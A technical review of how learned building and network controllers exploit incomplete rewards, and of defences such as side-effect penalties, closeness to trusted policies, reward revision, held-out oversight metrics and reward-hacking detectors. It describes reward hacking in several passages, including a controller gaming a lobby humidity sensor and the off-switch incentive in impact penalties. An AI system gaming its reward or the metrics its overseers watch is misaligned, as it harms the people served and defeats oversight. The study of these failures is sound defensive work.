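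Levina and colleagues compared a 10-level machine, a 100-level machine, a reward without memory and a Lagrange-multiplier reward. The 100-level controller saved the most energy. It operated close to its quality limits and temporarily violated them in difficult conditions, which the paper describes as using a "violation budget". The 10-level controller was more cautious, even compared with the multiplier version. The paper attributes the difference to the richer history in the larger machine, but the rounding may also explain part of it.

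Operating close to the limits is intended here, since the promise allows some loss. But the limits as written apply to each user, while the machines track averages over each group, so one user could repeatedly lose packets while the group's average stayed within the limit. The controller with 100 levels also switched the radio units between modes most often. Levina and colleagues interpret this as adaptability, but the reward has no separate term for any wear that switching causes.

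Memory also has less influence in this experiment than one would expect from the design. The discount factor was 0.2, so even if a penalty persisted indefinitely, its future effects together would count for only a quarter as much as its immediate effect.

### When limits conflict

Each added limit leaves the controller fewer actions to choose from. In the example building, floors of 6 on temperature compliance and 4 on air quality together use 52 units of the budget. The building can meet both floors on an ordinary day, when it has 75 units, but not on a hot day, when it has 50. Engineers who test the limits only in mild weather would miss the conflict. In the chiller trials, contradictory limits sometimes left the learned controller with no action to recommend.

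Someone has to decide in advance which limit should give way when they conflict. Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, build this ranking into the reward for a plant that serves nine university buildings in Australia. If the controller breaks a hard constraint, it receives only the penalty for the most important one it has broken. It can earn a positive reward only when it supplies the cooling the buildings need and keeps the returning water within its temperature range. Softer limits carry ordinary weights. In a two-month evaluation, the controller used 66.5 MWh, compared with 92.4 MWh for the existing rules.

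The remaining violations were of a soft limit, that a running chiller should carry at least 20% of its rated load. The learned controller went below this more often than the old rules did, mostly for short periods when demand was under 300 kW. Three of the four chillers are rated at 1,700 kW and need at least 340 kW to meet the limit, so only the small fourth chiller can meet it at such times. Musgrave and colleagues chose the hard constraints because they had been the most difficult to satisfy in experiments. That is a sensible way to get training to work, but the constraints that are hardest to satisfy are not necessarily the ones that matter most to the people who use or maintain the plant.

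### Limits on quantities that nobody measures directly

The carbon dioxide override takes the number of people from a schedule. If the schedule lists 100 people and 150 arrive, the override supplies enough fresh air for 100, and carbon dioxide settles at about 1,300 parts per million. The override would be working as specified, and a log of calculated values would show full compliance.

A learned controller can make this kind of error worse. Suppose a building has no humidity sensor, so engineers estimate humidity from room temperature, using a few weeks of measurements taken under the old control rules. The estimate works well while the chilled water stays at 42°F. Once the controller supplies warmer water, the rooms become damper at the same temperature, but the estimate does not change. Ali and colleagues had a related problem with their hotel simulator, which had learned from the old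 records to associate open valves with hot rooms.

Searching through many actions adds a second source of error. Suppose 100 possible settings would all produce 62% humidity, the limit is 60%, and the controller's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16 settings will appear to meet the limit, and the controller will have to choose one of these even though they all exceed it. A safety margin of one standard deviation, like the one in the chiller trials' action filter, would reduce the number to about two. In practice, similar settings tend to have similar errors, so the numbers would differ, but the selection would still favour settings whose humidity is underestimated.

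Standard accuracy figures may not show that a critic network, which estimates future reward, is poor at choosing actions. Shioda and colleagues compared the estimates of their trained controller's critic with the results of running the simulation forward. The correlation was 0.9995 over 470 possible actions in 30 situations, yet the critic picked the best action in only 7 of those situations. This can happen because future reward varies far more between situations than between the actions within one situation. A cost critic in the multiplier method could have the same weakness.

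Ziadi and colleagues tried to prove that a trained controller would keep all eight of their simulated houses between 20 and 26°C. They estimated how strongly temperatures respond to changes in the settings, the weather and other conditions. From this they calculated that a margin of about 1°C would cover situations slightly different from those recorded, and the recorded temperatures stayed at least that far inside the band. The certificate applies to a version retrained with 99% of the weight on comfort, not to the controllers that produced their main energy results.

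The proof also assumes that the records cover the whole operating range. Ziadi and colleagues measured coverage by the largest distance between any recorded state and its nearest neighbour. Two dense clusters of records with a wide gap between them would score well on this measure, even though a heatwave might push the building into a state in that gap.

Another option is to hand over control when the learned controller's estimate is unreliable. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a controller for a local power grid that calculates an uncertainty score for each action it chooses. If the score reaches a threshold, a conventional optimisation program takes over for that step, using an explicit model of the network and its limits. The designers set the threshold using a sample of critical situations, so they can decide what share of those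 situations the program should cover.

An override triggered by a high uncertainty score protects against unfamiliar situations better than against consistent errors. If the only humidity sensor is next to a vent that blows dry air, years of records will consistently show that the room is dry, even if it isn't. The uncertainty score will probably be low, so the learned controller will keep running the system.

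## Protecting quality dimensions that nobody listed

A limit on carbon dioxide protects air quality only if someone thinks to include it. *Correlated Proxies*, the paper that defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, argues that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to listing limits. To protect a dimension that neither the reward nor the limits cover, engineers can penalise side effects in general, keep the controller close to one they already trust, revise the reward at intervals, or have the controller infer what the designer left out.

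### Penalising side effects

In theory, the simplest protection is to forbid any change to what the reward omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build a proxy from the true objective $U$ by fixing every omitted attribute at its starting value:

$$\tilde U(s_{\mathcal J})=U\big(s_{\mathcal J},\,s^{(0)}_{\mathcal K}\big).$$

$\mathcal J$ is the set of attributes in the reward, and $\mathcal K$ is the set left out. By the paper's Proposition 2, the proxy equals the true objective as long as the controller keeps the omitted attributes at the values fixed in the proxy, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in the true objective.

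In the example building, this works very well if there is waste to remove. A controller that must hold air quality at 5 moves from (3, 3, 5), where the old rules left part of the budget unused, to (5, 5, 5), the best possible state. The same rule allows no improvement from (3, 3, 7.55), where the budget is fully used. It prevents the harmful part of trading air quality for energy, but also the early part, which would have raised the total from 13.55 to 15.

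The practical difficulty is holding constant something that nobody measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown. Attainable utility preservation is an attempt to protect them without a list. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the idea that breaking something usually makes many unrelated goals harder to achieve. The designer therefore supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each one, the controller learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the most it could still earn under that reward after taking action $a$, and compares this with the result of doing nothing, $\varnothing$:

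$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The penalty applies to increases as well as decreases in the controller's ability to earn the auxiliary rewards, partly so that it gains nothing by preventing people from switching it off. In small grid worlds, as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. The simplest version still failed one test because it compared outcomes only one step ahead, and disabling an off-switch took longer than that to have an effect. Corrosion and wear take much longer to appear, so a one-step comparison would probably miss them too.

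The penalty also depends on what the current state is compared with. If it is compared with the starting state, the penalty includes natural changes such as the weather. If it is compared with a world in which the controller had never acted, a robot can rescue a vase from disposal, collect its reward and then throw the vase away to cancel the penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion but does not claim to have found every bad incentive.

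*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The reward covered a task such as building a pattern but not damage to green cells, which the researchers counted separately. With a single auxiliary reward, the penalised agent did 28% to about 75% as much damage as an ordinary one, depending on the task. In the most chaotic of the four tasks, it did 39% as much damage and earned 11% more reward. When the researchers made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

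The method is a poor fit for a clammy office because its auxiliary reward depends on what the agent can observe. In SafeLife, that reward came from a neural network that compressed the agent's view of the game into one number, and that view included the green cells. If a building has no humidity sensor, an auxiliary reward computed from the building's readings can reflect humidity only through humidity's effects on other readings.

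The method also mainly protects against lasting damage. Suppose humidity is measured and an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step with dry air. With a discount factor of 0.996, as in Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, the controller can earn at most 250. Warming the water makes the air clammy for one step and lowers this to 249, so with their $\lambda$ of 0.67 the penalty is 0.0027. The penalty for making dry air permanently impossible would be 0.67. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which revisits the method, likewise describes it as encouraging "conservative, reversible behavior". Warming the water is reversible, but the people in the room still spend an afternoon in clammy air.

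If "doing nothing" means leaving the settings alone, the controller incurs the 0.0027 penalty once and can then keep the water warm without further penalty. Engineers could instead define "doing nothing" as whatever the old rules would do at that moment, so that the penalty discourages lasting departures from those rules.

### Staying close to a trusted controller

The old rules always sent out water at 42°F, which kept the air dry even though nobody had listed humidity as a goal. A controller that behaves much like those rules will probably keep the air dry too. This protection doesn't need a humidity sensor, because the plant always records its own settings.

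Many learned controllers already have some protection of this kind for a different reason. Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from a fixed log, without trial and error in the building. A decision rule called the behaviour policy produced the log. The learning algorithm has to estimate the value of actions that the log does not contain, and it favours those whose estimates are too high. The errors spread because each estimate depends on the estimate for the next step. Trying those actions in the building would soon expose the errors, but offline training does not allow this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) discuss the problem as extrapolation error in *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*.

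The usual remedy is behaviour regularisation, which keeps the new policy close to the behaviour policy. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls conservatism the field's dominant design principle. Some methods imitate the logged actions or limit how far the policy departs from them. Others deliberately underestimate the value of unfamiliar actions or subtract a penalty for uncertainty.

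In simulated buildings, Wang and colleagues cut power use by up to 12.1% compared with the baseline controller and reduced temperature violations by up to 28.5%. Their logs had to include some sub-optimal actions, which they produced by adding random noise. Real logs often lack this variety. Zhang and colleagues note that data centres under rule-based control record only a narrow range of states and actions. Operators who want larger savings may therefore have to vary the settings on purpose, but each variation they log also widens the range the algorithm treats as familiar.

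An uncertainty penalty does not reliably protect unmeasured quality, because it weakens as data accumulate. After a month of warm water, the forecasts of energy use at that setting will be accurate and the penalty small, whether or not anyone has checked the humidity. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, likewise distinguishes offline methods, which deal with a lack of data, from its own approach, which aims to keep a controller near a trusted policy because the reward is wrong.

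They call a proxy $\tilde R$ correlated with the true reward $R$ if the two have a correlation $r>0$ over the states and actions that a base policy visits. In other situations the correlation can break down, as it did for average speed in the motorway merge. Their Theorem 5.1 limits how much harm this can do:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_b,R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_b,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_b})}\right).$$

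$J$ is the expected return of the new policy $\pi$ or the base policy $\pi_b$, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the base policy. The occupancy measure $\mu$ records how often a policy reaches each combination of state and action, and $\chi^2$ measures how far apart the two policies' occupancy measures are. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If the square root of $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If it is 2, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward could fall.

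Training therefore maximises $J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If the old rules used warm water in 10% of steps and only the water setting mattered, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ would be 0.33 for a policy that used it in 20% of steps, 1.33 at 50% and 3 at 100%.

Comparing occupancy measures is stricter than comparing actions one at a time. In the insulin simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step looked like a small change, but it took the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Similarly, water that is half a degree warmer is a small change for an hour, but over a summer it may leave carpets and walls damp.

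Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators that Pan and colleagues used. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better. The last column gives the penalised policy's improvement over the base policy as a share of the improvement achieved by a policy trained on the true reward.

| Simulator | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward | Share of possible gain |
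|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 | 11% |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |

In every case the penalty turned a large loss into a gain over the base policy, although the penalised pandemic controller gave up almost nine-tenths of the available improvement. When the researchers penalised differences in actions alone, only the traffic controller improved on its base policy. These results are all probably optimistic, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which a building manager cannot do.

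*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports two further weaknesses. Nobody has a principled way to choose $r$ when the true reward is unknown, and the penalised controllers still visited some situations that the base policy never had. The second problem arose because the neural network that estimates the difference between the occupancy measures had too little training, and training it longer reduced the problem. The paper's own method optimises performance under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and it improved worst-case results. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features did less well when the true reward included a feature missing from training, such as an unlisted dimension of service quality.

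The theorem applies only if the new policy stays within situations the base policy has visited, which is a problem for a rule-based chiller plant. If the old rules always set the water to 42°F, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover 43°F. The old records would also provide little evidence of how the proxy and comfort are correlated when the water temperature changes.

A closeness penalty also applies equally to harmful and harmless departures. In the live chiller trials, a strict penalty would have discouraged the probably harmless saving from cooler condenser water as much as the saving from warmer chilled water. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes a way to estimate the savings from small departures before making any. The method replays a year of records in ten-minute steps and uses a model to predict how much energy slight changes to coolant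 temperature and flow would have saved, while requiring that cooling be preserved. Replaying the records with larger changes would suggest how much energy saving a tight limit prevents, though the predictions become less reliable further from the recorded conditions.

Finally, the trusted policy can drift. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller daily, so each new policy improved on recent behaviour. If a plant measures closeness from yesterday's policy and allows a change of half a degree Fahrenheit a day, the water can go from 42 to 47°F in ten days without breaking the rule. The nightly training planned for the two hotels could drift in the same way, because its penalty is based on the policy already in use. Measuring closeness from the original rules avoids this drift, but those rules may become a poor guide if the building's use changes, for example if a gym moves into a former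 office.

### Revising the reward at intervals

Both kinds of penalty can stop a controller from making trades that people would welcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people change the reward as conditions change. This cannot help with a controller that destroys things for no benefit, because such a controller could cause an enormous loss elsewhere for a tiny gain in proxy reward. The best guarantee against it is to switch it off at once (Proposition 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient controller, which lowers an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for something in the reward.

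Under that assumption, the result depends on each attribute's sensitivity, its value to people per extra unit of the budget. Theorem 3 applies when the designer can include only $J$ attributes and chooses the $J$ with strictly the highest sensitivities. Near the current state, any efficient change that raises the proxy then also raises the true objective, because it moves resources from attributes people value less at the margin to attributes they value more.

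The table shows how the sensitivities change in the example building.

| State $(e,t,h)$ | Energy and temperature | Air quality | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 7.55) | 0.167 | 0.066 | 13.55 |
| (4, 4, 6.56) | 0.125 | 0.076 | 14.56 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 15 |
| (5.5, 5.5, 3.81) | 0.091 | 0.131 | 14.81 |
| (6, 6, 1.73) | 0.083 | 0.289 | 13.73 |

It is right to reward only energy and temperature until (5, 5, 5), where all three sensitivities are equal and people should stop trading away air quality for the other two. Beyond that point, air quality is the most valuable attribute, so the reward should include it.

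Proposition 4 turns this into a procedure. At each review, people rank the attributes again and either update the reward or switch the controller off. The true objective is certain to keep improving between reviews if the controller cannot leave the region where Theorem 3 holds before the next review. That region shrinks as the sensitivities converge near the best state, so reviews must become more frequent there or the controller must move more slowly.

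Suppose the controller raises $e+t$ by one point a month, starting from 6. With monthly reviews, the managers stop it after four months at (5, 5, 5). If the first review comes after six months, air quality has already fallen to 1.73, but the total is 13.73, still slightly above where it began. Managers who ask only whether things are better than under the old rules will therefore let the controller continue. The managers need to ask occupants what they most want improved next, which is roughly a question about sensitivity.

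A plant could limit the speed of change by widening the permitted temperature range for chilled water by half a degree a month. Moving from 42 to 45°F would then take six months, and the operator would give up part of the saving in the meantime. But no practical limit is slow enough for operators to catch damage that takes years to appear, such as corrosion.

The procedure also depends on someone observing the full state at every review, including whatever the reward omits. The managers could not tell from energy and temperature data alone when they had reached (5, 5, 5). Someone has to visit the rooms, survey the occupants or measure the air, though they can do this far less often than the controller acts.

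Proposition 5 combines revision with a ban on side effects. At each stage, the reward covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the controller holds the others constant. In the building, the controller might first trade air quality against energy at a fixed temperature score, which leads to (5.74, 3, 5.74). Trading energy against temperature then gives (4.58, 4.58, 5.74), and further rounds approach (5, 5, 5). Under the model's assumptions, this process always converges to the best state. But the reward now has to include air quality in some rounds, so the managers would need to measure it well enough to train on.

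Contract law offers a precedent for deliberately leaving a specification incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that two parties may sign a simple contract and plan to renegotiate it once they have more information. They see the same choice in AI, where a designer can work longer on the reward or release the system and revise it later. Revising later is reasonable if the losses before the first review are small and reversible, such as clammy air, but a poor choice if they include ruined equipment.

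### Inferring what the designer meant

The designer's own omissions can be informative. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written reward $\tilde r$ as evidence about the true reward $r^*$, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(r^*\mid\tilde r)\ \propto\ P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\,P(r^*).$$

The key assumption in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) is that designers tend to choose a proxy reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. Suppose the designer imagined a plant that always supplies water at 42°F. The air there is always dry, so leaving humidity out of the reward does no harm, whether or not people care about it. The written reward therefore gives the controller no evidence about how people value humidity under other conditions, and the controller should be cautious about changing humidity.

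Suppose warmer water saves €10 a day, and two possible true rewards fit the written one equally well: one in which the resulting damp air costs nothing, and one in which it costs €15 a day. Warming the water gains €2.50 a day on average, but a controller that plans for the worse case would keep the water cold because warming it could lose €5 a day. The controller could also ask the user. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure for doing this in states where the system is highly uncertain. This would suit facility managers like those in the chiller trials, who struggled to list their constraints.

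*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these into one estimate of the reward they intended. A manager might forget humidity when writing a general reward but remember it when writing one for a muggy day. The method catches this omission only if somebody includes such a day among the environments.

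These methods infer how much people value the features in the controller's model. They can help if the building measures humidity but the designer left it out of the reward. If the model doesn't include humidity, the controller can't represent or act on uncertainty about how much people value it.

Feedback from occupants can reveal problems that nobody listed, because a person can report that a room is unpleasant without knowing why. In principle, engineers could fit a model to such reports and add its predictions to the reward. The model would still have to link each complaint to something the building records. Without humidity data, it might attribute complaints about clammy air to temperature, which could lead the controller to overcool the room.

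"Occupant-centric" control does not necessarily use feedback from occupants. In *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) predict how many people will be present and how the building will store and release heat. In simulation, their controller used 11.2% less energy than the best competing methods and reduced occupant discomfort by 44.2%. But they assessed comfort with an industry standard rather than occupants' votes, so the experiment does not test whether a controller can learn about a complaint nobody foresaw. To protect equipment, they wrote a term that discourages rapid changes of setting, which reduced fluctuations by 47.3%.

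### Rewards that are only sometimes visible

People can't answer a survey every five minutes, so a controller that learns from their answers can't see its reward at every step. A monitored Markov decision process describes this situation, in which the reward always exists but is only sometimes visible. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a monitor between the environment and the controller passes on either a number or the symbol $\bot$, which means that the reward was unobservable. The monitor has its own state, and the controller can take actions that affect what the monitor will reveal, sometimes with a penalty. For example, a controller could wake a sleeping base station to count the phones that nobody was serving.

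A separate symbol for missing rewards keeps them from being counted as zeros. Suppose a clammy day lowers the reward by 4 points and the managers survey occupants on one day in ten. If the software records the other nine days as 0, constant clamminess appears to lower the reward by only 0.4 points a day, and the controller will accept it for any saving worth more than that. Keeping the missing values separate lets a model estimate them from the days with surveys. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) discusses such reward models and notes that requiring an observation for every combination of state and action would restrict their use. A model that generalises needs fewer observations, but surveys taken only on mild mornings would give it little basis for estimating the reward on a humid evening.

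*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) distinguishes this problem from active reinforcement learning, where the controller can always see the reward by accepting a penalty. Real monitoring is often less dependable. A manager can send a survey and get no replies, or an operator can wake a base station when nobody is nearby. The controller may also have to take an action that looks wasteful, such as running the plant at an unusual setting on a survey day, to find out how people respond.

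The literature calls a case hopeless when the reward is never observable. Pump wear would be such a case if the company replaced its pumps on a fixed schedule and never inspected them. However much it explored, the controller could not learn how fast it was wearing the pumps out, so the operator would have to keep the controller's behavior close to the old rules or start inspecting the pumps.

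## Detecting a decline in unmeasured quality

Oversight metrics are quantities that people monitor but keep out of the controller's reward. Like an operator's inspection of pumps for wear, they provide evidence that is independent of the reward. They can come from temporary sensors, test devices that imitate a user, surveys or complaints.

### Keeping a metric out of the reward

A metric becomes less useful as a check once engineers add it to the reward. Suppose a building has one humidity sensor, in the lobby. Under the old rules, the lobby and the offices are about equally dry, so the lobby reading is a good estimate for the whole building. After engineers add the reading to the reward, the controller can score higher by drying the air everywhere or by running only the lobby's air-handling unit harder. The second option uses less energy, so the controller chooses it, and the lobby stays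 at 50% humidity while the offices become damp. The sensor is as accurate as before, but its reading no longer indicates how humid the offices are.

If humidity matters, the reward or the constraints should cover it, but engineers can hold back some of the sensors as a check. For example, they could put humidity loggers in ten randomly chosen rooms and use only five of them in the reward. If those five rooms stay dry while the other five get damper, the controller is limiting humidity only in the rooms that affect its reward. Machine learning researchers test models on data kept out of training for the same reason.

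Engineers can undo this separation without changing the reward. If they train eight controllers and keep the one with the best readings at the withheld loggers, they have optimised for those loggers too. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard document for learned systems in which designers list any metric used for tuning among the performance metrics, even if the reward omits it, and list oversight metrics separately.

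Temporary sensors are often enough to detect a decline. Engineers should install them before the learned controller starts, because afterwards they can get a baseline only by running the old rules again. The measurements should also cover the conditions in which a decline is most likely. For example, if an office becomes humid in July, measurements from two dry weeks in April would reveal little.

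### Gray failure and probes that imitate a user

In large computing services, monitoring can similarly show a healthy system while customers get poor service. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem from experience with Microsoft's cloud systems. A component that stops completely is fairly easy to detect, but in a gray failure the component keeps running and works badly. A summary of the paper, also titled *Gray failure* (2017), quotes examples such as random packet loss, unreliable reading and writing of data, and severe slowdowns.

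Huang and colleagues call the key feature differential observability, meaning that failure detectors may miss a problem that is already affecting applications. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020), a blog post about the paper, gives a simple example. Test programs inside a data centre get fast answers from a service, but customers outside have spent an hour trying to reach it through an overloaded firewall. The tests are accurate, but they don't follow the route that customers use. In their talk *Gray Failure* (2024), seven years after the original paper, Li and Huang still attribute the major availability breakdowns in cloud systems to faults of this kind.

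In a gray failure, a fault affects users but the system's monitoring misses it. A chiller plant with sensors on its main supply pipe can likewise miss discomfort if nobody measures conditions at the desks. But a gray failure has a fault to repair, whereas a learned controller that makes the air clammy may be working exactly as specified, so a technician who looks for a broken part may find none.

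A probe for detecting a decline in unmeasured quality should make the same demands on the system as a user would, from the same place. For a website, that means sending ordinary requests from outside the firewall. For a mobile network, the probe could be a test phone at the edge of the coverage area, and for a power grid, a voltage logger in the last house on the line. The test phone should store its results, because it can't send them over the mobile network when it has no signal.

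A few probes can easily miss a small group of badly served people. If 5% of locations have no service, 20 randomly placed probes have a 64% chance of including at least one such location. With 45 probes, the chance is 90%. Operators who suspect that service is worst at the edges can use fewer probes by placing them there.

Existing equipment can also serve as a probe. Huang's Panorama system analyses a program's code to turn any of its components into an observer of the others. In infrastructure, the equivalent is equipment that depends on the controlled service and already keeps records. For example, a solar inverter that shuts down because of high voltage has measured the voltage at a house where the grid operator may have no sensor. Someone then has to collect the records and compare those made under the old controller with those made under the new one.

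### Surveys and complaints

Occupants can report problems that no device measures, but only if the reporting form lets them describe what they noticed. If it offers only "too hot" and "too cold", many people will report clammy air as heat. Answers to an open question about what was unpleasant would take longer to analyse but would be more likely to reveal the humidity.

Surveys need many answers to detect a small change. To detect a rise in dissatisfied occupants from 20% to 25%, with a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, a survey needs about 1,090 independent answers under each controller. Surveying the same people under both controllers can reduce the number, because each person's answers can then be compared with each other. It also helps if they don't know which controller is running.

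Complaints are cheaper to collect but harder to interpret. Most people never report a minor discomfort, some stop reporting it after nothing changes, and others solve it themselves. Gilbert and colleagues use the term exogenous feedback for cases where a deployed system changes the surrounding world in ways its specification does not cover. For example, tenants in a clammy office might bring in fans and small dehumidifiers. Complaints would fall, and the extra electricity would not appear on the chiller plant's meter, so both the service and the energy saving would look better than they were.

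### How long a comparison takes

Even reliable complaint records may contain too few complaints for a short trial. Suppose a building receives an average of 2 complaints a day under the baseline controller, and the learned controller raises the true rate to 2.5. The two run on alternate days, as in the DeepMind and Trane trials. If complaints arrive independently, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. At 5% significance, the test has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. With 80% power, it has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of days needed with each controller is roughly

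$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times(2+2.5)}{(2.5-2)^2}\approx141.$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. With two controllers, the trial would last 282 days. A three-month alternating trial provides only about 45 days for each controller, which gives roughly a 35% chance of detecting the rise. The complaint rate would have to increase by nearly half, to about 2.9 a day, for a trial of that length to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

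The required time depends heavily on the details, as these variations on the example show.

| Trial | Days needed per controller |
|---|---|
| Original example | 141 |
| Complaints cluster, so the variance is twice the mean | 282 |
| One complaint in five arrives a day late | 392 |
| Weaker standard of evidence | 51 |
| Humidity loggers instead of complaints | 23 |

Clustering is likely in practice because one bad afternoon can prompt several people to call. Late complaints are an even bigger problem in an alternating trial because they count against the wrong controller. If one in five arrives a day late, the apparent rates are 2.4 and 2.1, and the difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. Staff can avoid this by recording when the problem occurred. Longer blocks, such as alternate weeks, also help but make the weather less comparable between controllers.

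The weaker standard in the table tests only for an increase and accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm. That is too lax for a published claim, but reasonable if the only consequence of an alarm is a room inspection. The last row assumes that humidity rises by 5 percentage points and that its daily average has a standard deviation of 6 points. Measuring humidity directly detects the decline much faster than waiting for complaints.

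A trial that finds no significant rise in complaints may therefore be weak evidence that complaints did not rise. If complaints averaged 2.0 a day in one 45-day period and 2.3 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of about 0.3 complaints a day to a rise of about 0.9. Operators should publish that interval along with the energy saving, so that readers can see that the trial did not rule out an increase of almost half.

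### Comparing a controller's actions with trusted ones

People complain only after they have experienced worse service, but engineers can examine a controller's behaviour earlier, in a simulator. Pan and colleagues set out a way to test such checks. They provide a trusted policy, which people have verified as acceptable though not necessarily the best available. A detector must then classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward.

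Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes in the traffic and COVID-19 simulators. They chose a small or medium-sized network as the trusted policy in each setting, because these did reasonably well without reward hacking. One of the researchers labelled the other policies by their true reward, and the team left ambiguous cases out of the benchmark. This left 74 policies across five tasks.

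Their baseline detectors work in four steps:

1. Run the unknown policy several times, five in the traffic simulator and 32 in the COVID-19 simulator.
2. At regular intervals, compare the probabilities it gives to each action with those the trusted policy would give in the same state.
3. Calculate a distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Combine the distances from the whole run into one score, using either their mean or their range.

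One of the distances is the Hellinger distance. For a list of separate actions, the definition that Pan and colleagues use becomes

$$H(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_a\left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the trusted policy sets the chilled water to 42°F 90% of the time and 45°F 10% of the time, and a new policy does the reverse. The distance between them is 0.4, on a scale from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap.

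The next table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is another measure of distance between probability distributions.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
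| Merge, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed monitored only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average velocity | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost omitted | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector was close to guessing on at least one task. The mean did best on some tasks and the range on others, perhaps because a few very unusual decisions affect the range more than the mean. Someone with a new controller would not know which to use. There are also only 21 pairs to rank, from seven problematic and three acceptable policies, so 81% means that the detector ranked 17 correctly.

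Pan and colleagues also give F-1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector catches). All three detectors scored 0.824 on the first task. A detector that flagged every policy would have scored the same, because seven of the ten policies were problematic. The scores also use the best threshold for each task, which an operator could find only with a set of policies already labelled good or bad.

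Using a conventional controller as the trusted policy causes another problem. If the old controller always sets the water to 42°F, a new controller that always chooses 42.1°F has a Hellinger distance of 1 from it, and so does one that always chooses 47°F. Engineers would need a measure that reflects the physical size of the change.

### Why a different policy may not be worse

Distance from a trusted policy doesn't indicate whether a change is good or bad. A detector could flag a probably harmless change, like the cooler condenser water in the chiller trials, and miss small changes that add up to serious harm, like the slightly lower insulin doses in the simulated patient.

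The trusted policy may also be a poor guide in some comparisons, because the detector uses states that the new policy reaches and the trusted policy may never have operated in them. A network trained on dry rooms can still produce an action for a damp one, but the action may not be sensible.

Comparing the new controller's behaviour with the old one's is more useful for deciding where to measure than for judging quality. If the new controller supplies warmer water mainly on mild, humid mornings, engineers can put loggers in the rooms on those mornings to find out whether the change made the air worse.

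In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six kinds of detector and tested them on games, simulated robots and other artificial tasks. On 2,156 expert-labelled training episodes, the combination had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%.

Two of the detectors compare the proxy with the true objective, one through their ratio and the other through their correlation. Removing either one lowered the F1 score more than removing any of the other four. The two most valuable detectors therefore need a measurement of the true objective, which operators lack when quality is unmeasured. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their framework requires a well-defined true objective.

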